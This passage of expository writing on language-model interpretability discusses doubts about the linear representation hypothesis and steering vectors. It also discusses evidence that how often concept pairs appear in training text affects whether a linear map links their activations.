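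The strong form of the linear representation claim, that all features are linear, looks doubtful for now. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that directions approximate some features well over a useful range. It is still unclear what determines which features can be approximated this way.

How often things appear in training text may partly determine whether a model represents them linearly. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Merullo and colleagues (2025) that tested whether a linear map can turn a model's activation for one thing into its activation for a related thing. This worked for pairs that often appear together in training text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. A map between two sets of activations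 is more complicated than a single direction, and the correlation with frequency doesn't show that frequency is the cause. But sentiment words and famous names are very common in training text, so the two studies may have tested cases where linear structure is easiest to find.
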